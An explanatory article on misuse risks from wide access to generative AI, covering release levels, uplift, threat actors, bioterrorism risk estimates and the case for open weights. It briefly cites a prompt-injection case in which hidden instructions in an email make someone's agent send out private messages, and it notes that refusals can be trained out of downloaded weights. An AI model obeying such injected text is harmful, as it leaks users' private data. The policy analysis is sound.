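# Risks from individuals gaining access to powerful generative AI tools

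## What access to powerful generative AI means

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The most capable systems write working programs, explain laboratory methods and imitate a particular person's voice. Almost anyone with an internet connection can use some version of them. Many researchers and officials worry that this access lets one person, or a few people, do harm that once took a team of experts or a government. Others think wide access does far more good than harm, or that it would be more dangerous for a few companies and states to keep the strongest systems for themselves.

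"Access" can mean typing questions into a company's website or keeping a copy of the model at home. A person with their own copy has much more control over the model, and the company is far less able to stop them.

### Weights, chatbots and agents

A generative model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a structure for combining them. When a user types a request, the text passes through a first layer of weights, the result passes through the next layer, and so on until the model produces a response (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

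A model's weights start as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, articles and web pages, so that after "four score and seven" it produces "years". A second, much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, turns this word-predictor into something useful, such as a chatbot that answers questions. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

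Rescorla puts the cost of initially training a model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing model is relatively cheap and the smallest models run on an ordinary laptop. Anyone who obtains a model's weights therefore avoids the cost of initial training and can afford to alter the model.

Most people encounter a model as a chatbot, where they type messages and read its replies. An application programming interface (API) lets another program send the requests, so a business can build the model into its own product, or a spammer can generate text in bulk. An agent is a model that can also take actions. As Rescorla describes it, a wrapper program sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools, such as searching the web, reading a file or running a command. If the model's output names a tool, the wrapper runs it and sends the result back to the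 model, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. An agent that books meetings might check two calendars and then send the invitations. An agent with access to a command line can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

AI agents matter for misuse because they carry out part of a task themselves, so a person relies less on their own skill than they would when following a chatbot's advice.

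### From internal use to public download

Developers can let outsiders reach a model in many ways. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels between a fully closed system and a fully open one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar ladder in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on. Put together, with what the developer keeps at each step, the options look like this:

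| Form of release | Example | What the developer can see | What it can refuse | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Google's Flamingo | All use | Every outsider | Everything |
| Hosted, for vetted users | Anthropic's Mythos | Requests and outputs | Users and requests | Access, or the whole model |
| Hosted, public chatbot or app | Midjourney's image generator | Requests and outputs | Users and requests | Access, or the whole model |
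| Hosted, through an API | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Requests and outputs | Users, requests and excessive volume | Access, or the whole model |
| Download for approved people | Meta's first LLaMA | Who received the first copies | A copy to anyone else | Nothing, once copies spread |
| Public download of weights | DeepSeek's R1 | Nothing of private use | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public download of weights, data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Nothing of private use | Nothing | Nothing |

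Levels of access differ most sharply between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) notes that the developer of a hosted model can still update the filters, watch for suspicious patterns, cut off a user or shut the model down. With an open-weight model the developer can do none of these, so it has to take any precautions before release.

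The table's categories are less distinct in practice. Vetting can fail because the developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user shares a screen or a password. Vetted users also include outside examiners. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API before its release. A hosted model could also move to the bottom of the table if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

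Large sharing sites such as Hugging Face can remove a downloadable model, which deters casual users but does not stop a determined person from finding another copy. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Licences forbid some uses, but users may ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

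Downloading a model is also easier than running it. The largest models need specialised hardware that few individuals own, although anyone can rent it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, measured the gap on one general index of ability. The best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points, the best model that fits on a single server trailed by ten, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip trailed by 23.

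People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the standard definition requires. Misuse depends on the weights, because a person who has them can run and alter a model without knowing how it was made.

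### Misuse, safeguards and uplift

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If an agent deletes a company's records by mistake, that is a malfunction. If thousands of firms adopt agents and junior staff cannot find work, that is a systemic effect, which can occur without anyone intending harm or making an error. Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to carry out. That person may not be the system's user. Rescorla gives the example of an attacker's email with hidden instructions that cause someone else's agent to send out private messages. This is misuse by the attacker, although the system has also failed its user.

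Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They include refusals that the developer trains into the model, automatic filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and bans. Refusals are part of the model's weights, so a downloaded copy includes them, but a skilled user can train them away. Monitoring and bans are possible only when a provider hosts the model.

Whether harmful help from AI matters depends on what the person could have done without it. Uplift is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Researchers measure it by giving people the same task, randomly assigning them different tools and comparing the results. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a harmless task. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, some with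 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and some with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done with only a search engine. In a study of misuse, the wrong comparison could make the same model look harmless or alarming. Similarly, the marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk that the release adds beyond what people could already do.

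### Who might misuse a model

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report from OpenAI, sorts people who might abuse the company's early language models by skill and resources. The lowest tier is low-skilled people acting out of ideology or curiosity. Next are programmers able to build a tool for a purpose such as spam, and the highest tier is well-funded groups with long-term plans, such as state-sponsored groups. According to the report, money, politics or a wish for chaos could motivate people in any tier.

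Zhang scores each actor separately on technical skill with AI, knowledge of the field in question, organisation, equipment, money and time, because skill and money do not always rise together. A lone person usually scores low on most of these but may still be skilled. One tier in a scheme from the research institute RAND, which Zhang summarises, is a single competent hacker with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and a home computer. A small group can divide the work. Zhang's example is a cell of homegrown extremists who have little money or equipment but know their subject and can take their time.

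Criminal businesses have specialists and a budget, and they aim to make money. This limits the harms they pursue, since a fraud ring gains nothing from an epidemic, but it also gives them a reason to adopt anything that makes a crime cheaper or easier to repeat. States have the most resources, including experts they already employ, and are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

An expert needs only marginal help from a model, as Zhang notes, while someone without training may depend on it for steps that an expert would find routine. The worry about individuals is therefore mostly about novices, people with little or no training in the field who want to cause serious harm but lack the means. Companies define novices differently, so two companies can both report that their models give novices little help and mean quite different people. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers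 as they stood in April 2026. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe any actor.

### From GPT-2 to the end of 2026

The argument over release began in earnest with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the next two in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Before the full release, it gave four research organisations early access and watched online forums for signs of abuse. Solaiman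 and colleagues found people discussing misuse, mostly with a limited grasp of the technology, but no direct misuse in public forums. They added that states and skilled criminals would be hard to spot this way. They also found that the model did not stay secret for long, as students at two universities replicated it within months and one group published its version.

Later attempts at partial release were less successful. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers approved case by case. CyberScoop reported in March that someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan and that copies had spread across the internet. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta in a letter that it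 should have known this would happen (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). Meta deliberately published the weights of later Llama models.

Chinese companies then took a leading part in releasing open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. That August, OpenAI published weights for the first time since GPT-2. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computing power, which is one motive for doing so. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. Anthropic, by contrast, had kept Mythos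 from the public because of the model's hacking ability and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public hosted model, though laboratories may have had models of that strength in private earlier.

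AI agents now finish work that would take a skilled person a day. METR rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take an expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for software work, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that newer models were also getting harder to measure. A long time horizon does not make an agent reliable in a real job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks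 from its own office, none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Where the positions part

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote in a letter that open models let many more people find and fix flaws, and that they keep a few companies from dominating the field. They also warned that a published model stays available to criminals permanently, whereas a company can update and police a model that it hosts.

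Part of the disagreement is about facts. Everyone agrees that models sometimes give some people dangerous information, but people disagree about how much it helps a novice in a real laboratory or network rather than a test, and whether the same tools help defenders more than attackers. It also matters how well safeguards on hosted models withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and whether anyone can use the months before an open-weight model catches up to prepare.

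Even with better measurements, people can still disagree about access. Solaiman described the underlying tension as one between concentrating power and reducing risk, and people who agree on every number may differ over whether they fear a stranger with a powerful tool more than a company that decides who may have one. They can also disagree about who should make that decision, which is now mostly made by the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give it to regulators, who would set different levels of access for learning, exploration and frontier research.

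## The case that wide access lets a few people do great harm

The fear that powerful tools could let individuals do great harm is older than generative AI. In his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require none of these, and could bring about "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

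In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied Joy's argument to AI. Fortune (2026) noted that he had warned about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons for years before the essay. He reasons that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that very few people have had both. If AI gives almost anyone the ability, motive becomes the main limit on the number of attackers. The share of people with that motive may be tiny, but a tiny share of a billion users can still be a lot of people.

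### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

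Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

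In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could only persuade other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government closed every physics department, the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some of them would work it out, as would scientists in other countries. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would be nearly impossible. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. This didn't happen in the real world because the materials for a nuclear bomb are hard to make, which nobody knew in advance.

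In this scenario, if every person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population will contain hundreds of people who do it. Together they could destroy civilisation even if no single attacker could, since building hundreds of bombs and moving them to hundreds of cities would still be very hard for one person.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death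 of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Leaving the default condition could require pervasive surveillance and much stronger global government, which many people also fear.

A technology can be harder to use than the glass-and-metal bomb and still leave the world vulnerable, and the more harm one success does, the harder it can be. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive that, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If those five people could spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

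Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. His paper predates today's chatbots, and its main real-world example is do-it-yourself biology. A general-purpose model matters to his argument because it could make an existing route to mass harm easier, so that a few semi-skilled people could do what once took a team of specialists. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term concerns, partly because so much of the work involves software and because AI lowers the barriers to both.

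### When one release is enough

Harm can also come from people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and any of them can be wrong. If the step is harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to make it happen.

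If each actor goes ahead with probability *p*, each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of acting recklessly, the chance that at least one does is just under 10 per cent with ten actors, about 63 per cent with 100, and more than 99 per cent with 500. The risk rises only because there are more actors, as each one's chance stays the same.

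In the paper, *p* comes from the size of the errors. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and each actor's estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step is worthwhile, and with only four actors the chance that someone takes it is about half.

The formula assumes that the actors decide independently. AI developers read the same research and watch what their rivals do, so their decisions are correlated. If 100 developers all shared exactly the same judgement, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 1 per cent, not 63. Shared judgement can also increase the risk, because a mistake that everyone makes raises *p* for all of them at once.

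Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can reverse it. The group that published its own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the full model seems to have done little harm. Bostrom and colleagues give a more harmful example from 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

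Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by deferring to a majority vote. They also raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that a bias towards acting alone did some good. This leaves open whether AI developers today are too cautious or not cautious enough.

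### Working out the expected harm

The same arithmetic applies to people who intend harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a billion people use a model and 100 of them, or one in ten million, are intent on mass harm. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is 0.01. If AI raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number becomes 1.

If the expected number of successful attacks is 1 and the 100 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent, up from about 1 per cent without AI.

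Of these factors, AI has changed only the chance that an attempt succeeds. It has not made anyone want to kill, and the number of users matters only because it determines how many would-be attackers have access. But the factors may be linked, since an attack that looks feasible could tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person or a group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimates draw on past cases, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey. Righetti then asked what would happen if a future AI system enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack. The estimates assume that nobody adds new protections.

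| Factor | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Able biology PhDs who would try in a year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Able science and engineering graduates who would try | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
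| Other able people who would try | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Chance of such an epidemic in a year** | **0.15%** | **1.05%** |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **2,000** | **14,000** |

Most of the increase comes from the number of people with the ability, which rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are less likely than trained biologists to try to cause one. The expected deaths are an average across very different years. In almost every year nobody dies in such an epidemic, but in a rare year millions might.

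Righetti's ranges are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year without the AI system and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. But agreement among reviewers is not evidence, and the estimates of how many people would try are especially shaky because they are fractions of one in a million based on very few cases. If the true rates were ten times lower, the risk would be too.

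### Hobbyists, postdocs and governments

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compared how likely biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments are to be behind a harmful biological release. In their model, an actor has to complete a chain of independent steps. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but weak actors are far more numerous. Sandberg and Nelson found that a release would probably come from a powerful actor, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

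An example with made-up numbers shows why. A strong team has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, a hobbyist has a 30 per cent chance, and there are 100 hobbyists for every strong team. With six steps, the team succeeds 53 per cent of the time and each hobbyist 0.07 per cent, so a success is about seven times more likely to come from the team than from all 100 hobbyists combined. With two steps, the success rates are 81 and 9 per cent, and a success is about eleven times more likely to come from the hobbyists.

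AI could shorten the chain of steps an attacker must complete by doing one of them, or by making one so easy that almost anyone could do it. But Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty, where the hardest step matters most. A chatbot that helps with five easy steps but not with the hard sixth would therefore change little.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new organism spreads outside the laboratory is by far the hardest step in creating a new disease. The spread depends mostly on the people and surroundings the organism meets, so no amount of intelligence could work it out from the organism alone. Montague concludes that only well-funded actors who deliberately seek harm could create a new disease with global effects, and that governments should look for large secret programmes instead of restricting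 everyone.

This seriously challenges the idea that AI could help someone working alone create a new plague. The challenge is weaker for known diseases, which already spread. Montague expects authorities to recognise and contain a known disease more easily, because they would already know how it behaves and might have vaccines. Righetti's 20 per cent chance that an attack grows into an epidemic is a guess, and experts disagree on the question.

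### What attackers managed before AI

The argument is stronger if the harm one person can do has been growing for a long time. *Misuse Risks*, a teaching text from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes such a trend, in which one person could harm perhaps five people with a rock, 100 with an early bomb and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. The last figure doesn't belong in the series, because it took a government to build that weapon and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

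The economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology believed that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed this for any of these harms. This is a fair criticism of the claimed trend, but it does not rule out a sudden change like the one in the easy-nukes story, where the years before 1933 would have given no warning.

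A more direct objection is that few people want to kill on a huge scale, and those who do are seldom capable of it. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei puts the toll at 14 dead and hundreds injured. Aum had also tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them.

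Aum's biological weapons programme failed even though the cult was well funded. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Estimates for the biological weapons programmes of South Africa and Iraq are about $30 million and $80 million. Sceptics can argue that a rich, determined group with years to prepare killed 14 people, so a lone novice with a chatbot would probably do less harm. Those who fear the danger can reply that Aum had the motive, money and patience, and lacked only competence, which AI might provide.

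Which reading is better depends on why Aum failed. If its members lacked information or advice about what had gone wrong, a good model could have helped them a lot. It could have helped less if they lacked laboratory skills or if the need for secrecy held them back.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The suspected sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US biodefence programme. If Ivins was responsible, expertise and a respectable career do not always prevent someone from attacking. Such attacks have been very rare, though, even though many biologists have relevant skills. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), Swiss life scientists pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years and that the letters were the only large-scale misuse of research so far. Most of them considered the risk of such misuse very low compared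 with other criminal and terrorist threats. Anthrax also does not spread from person to person, so the letters are weak evidence of how many people an expert could kill with a contagious disease.

The small number of attacks is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks, because people seldom attempt what they believe to be impossible. According to Righetti, the usual explanation for the lack of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely tried. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The post does not estimate how many, and by its own description it relies on "vibes and heuristics". The historical record alone cannot show whether almost nobody wants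 this kind of harm or whether those who do have been put off by the difficulty.

### If skill no longer comes with restraint

Amodei accepts that skilled attackers have been rare, but gives a reason this could change. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career. They have a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. The people most likely to want to commit mass murder often lack the patience and training to do it. People capable of such an attack therefore tend to be unlikely to attempt one, with exceptions such as Ivins and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

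AI could break that link. Amodei fears that a model will coach an ordinary person for weeks or months, working out what went wrong after each failure, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer. This worries him more than the chance that a model will recite secret facts. The "disturbed loner" would then have the abilities of a trained virologist without the life that normally goes with them. Uplift trials can test how far models can do this for a novice.

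Righetti's estimates only partly fit the idea that skill goes with restraint. In the table, trained biologists who are able to make a virus are ten times as likely to try as science and engineering graduates who are able to. But these rates are for one kind of attack, and a biologist who wants to kill is more likely than an engineer to think of using a virus, so the difference doesn't show that biologists are more violent.

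Amodei thinks the best objection is that a violent person might not want to carry out a biological attack, even if a model could guide them through it. The disease might infect the attacker, it would be hard to aim at particular victims, and it does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Most of them may also be unable to manage the months of careful work required. Amodei replies that motives can change, and that some terrorists are patient and committed, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

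The size of the risk matters even though such an attack would only have to succeed once, because the same is true of any catastrophe, however unlikely. If each year is treated as independent and nobody adds new protections, Righetti's central estimates imply that the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would rise from about 1.5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

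## The case for wide and open access

Righetti's estimates compare a world with a dangerous AI system to one without it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has a narrower choice, because search engines, textbooks and other models will exist either way. Defenders of openness argue that a release should be judged by how much harm it adds, and that for many kinds of misuse nobody has shown that it adds much. They also think that society can stop most attacks after the attacker has gained access to a model, and that restricting access causes harm too.

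### Counting only the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. AI-written phishing is a good example for applying them. Phishing emails trick readers into giving away passwords or money, and language models can write convincing ones.

The first step is to identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The claim that AI will help scammers is too vague to test. A more specific claim is that a small-time fraudster could use an open-weight model to phish for passwords from a large company's staff. An intelligence service would use different methods and need less help.

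The second step is to work out the existing risk, since fraudsters sent phishing emails long before chatbots existed. The third is to list the existing defences, such as spam filters and browser warnings about fake websites. In an invented example, the fraudster would have sent 1,000 emails without AI. A filter stops 95 per cent of them, so 50 arrive, and 4 per cent of those work, which gives the fraudster two passwords.

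The fourth step is to assess the evidence of added risk. If better writing raises the success rate from 4 to 6 per cent, the fraudster gets three passwords instead of two. The model has added one, so a study that attributed all three to it would overstate its effect threefold. The open model may have added nothing over a hosted one, which will also write a polite email asking someone to check an invoice. Volume could matter more than style. If the model lets the fraudster send 10,000 tailored emails, the total rises to 30 passwords.

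The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. They can use AI to retrain filters. But Cofense's *Phishing No Longer Looks Wrong* (2026) argues that AI-written messages vary so much and look so normal that they strain both filters and staff training. Cofense sells phishing defences, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The last step is to state the assumptions. This example assumes that the filter catches AI-written emails as often as human-written ones. If its catch rate fell from 95 to 90 per cent, the original 1,000 emails would yield six passwords instead of three, a bigger change than the better writing made.

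Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of targeted phishing, for instance, did not cover existing defences or evidence of added risk. Incomplete studies don't show that the risk is small, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the research was insufficient to judge it.

Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method does not always favour release. In two trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They made the first judgement in February 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way, and models have since become far better at hacking. They also warn that the method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and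 any danger that nobody has thought of yet.

### Defences downstream of the model

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attacker has to put its output to use, because a model usually lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A phisher might ask it to summarise someone's public posts and then write that person a persuasive email, but marketing departments make the same requests. The harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own program, which strings the requests together, so a developer that tried to block every part of the plan would also block a lot of ordinary office work.

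A mail provider has better evidence of phishing than a model developer does. It can check whether an unknown sender has just written to 400 employees with a link to a day-old website, and this works whether the attacker used an open model, a hosted one or none. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly guard against biological weapons by having suppliers screen orders for materials. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* extends the idea to financial services, social media platforms and sellers of fertiliser. A bank, for example, can protect a customer by delaying a suspicious transfer, whether a person or an AI wrote the message that fooled them.

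The argument is strongest for attacks made up of innocent-looking parts. It is weaker for requests that are suspicious by themselves, such as a stranger asking how to make a known virus more contagious, because refusing them deprives the public of very little. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse deters casual attackers but is too brittle to be the main defence.

Downstream defences also have to be in place to work. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives the example of "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The early internet was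 less secure, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it.

Advocates of open access prefer spending on defence to restricting models, because they expect open-weight models to catch up with restricted ones within a few months. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would need more and more control over what people may publish. The United States once tried to restrict the spread of encryption software by imposing export controls and opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually dropped the investigation and relaxed the controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

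Encryption is a favourable example, though, because its main use is protection. The lesson applies less well to a capability that helps attackers more than defenders. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it to fix things. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

### What people gain from open weights

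In July 2026 many companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Many of the signatories sell computing power or build products on open models, so they stand to gain if these models remain unrestricted. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry risks, but argue that closed models do too, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

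Outside research is one of the better-supported benefits of open weights. Researchers need the weights to study how a model represents an idea internally, and an API does not reveal them. Published weights also stay available, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them. Users of hosted models benefit as well. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed developers often adopt safety techniques that others worked out on open models. But weights without the training data support only some kinds of audit. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need to compare a model's outputs with its training data to learn how it came to be biased.

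Open-weight models can protect privacy because users can run them on their own machines. A hospital can use one without patient records leaving the building, though criminals who run these models get the same privacy.

Open weights also make it easier to compete. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in early 2024. A start-up avoids that expense by downloading them. Customers are harder to lock in to one provider when they can run a model anywhere. Competition would leave fewer products dependent on one company's model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that dependence to the reliance on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran it that a single worm could infect a large share of them.

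Open weights only partly solve this, because they do nothing about the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if many products depend on a few open models, a flaw in one spreads to all the products built on it. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models, so they had to infer it from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run.

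Open weights also offer independence to governments outside the United States and China. A country can adapt a downloaded model to its own language and keep using it even if the developer, or the developer's government, cuts off access to hosted models. Members of the US Senate (2026) criticised an order that the Commerce Department had issued to Anthropic that June under a rarely used power. They warned in a letter that unpredictable decisions about American models push buyers towards Chinese open-weight ones. Hedlin (2026) says in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer alternatives.

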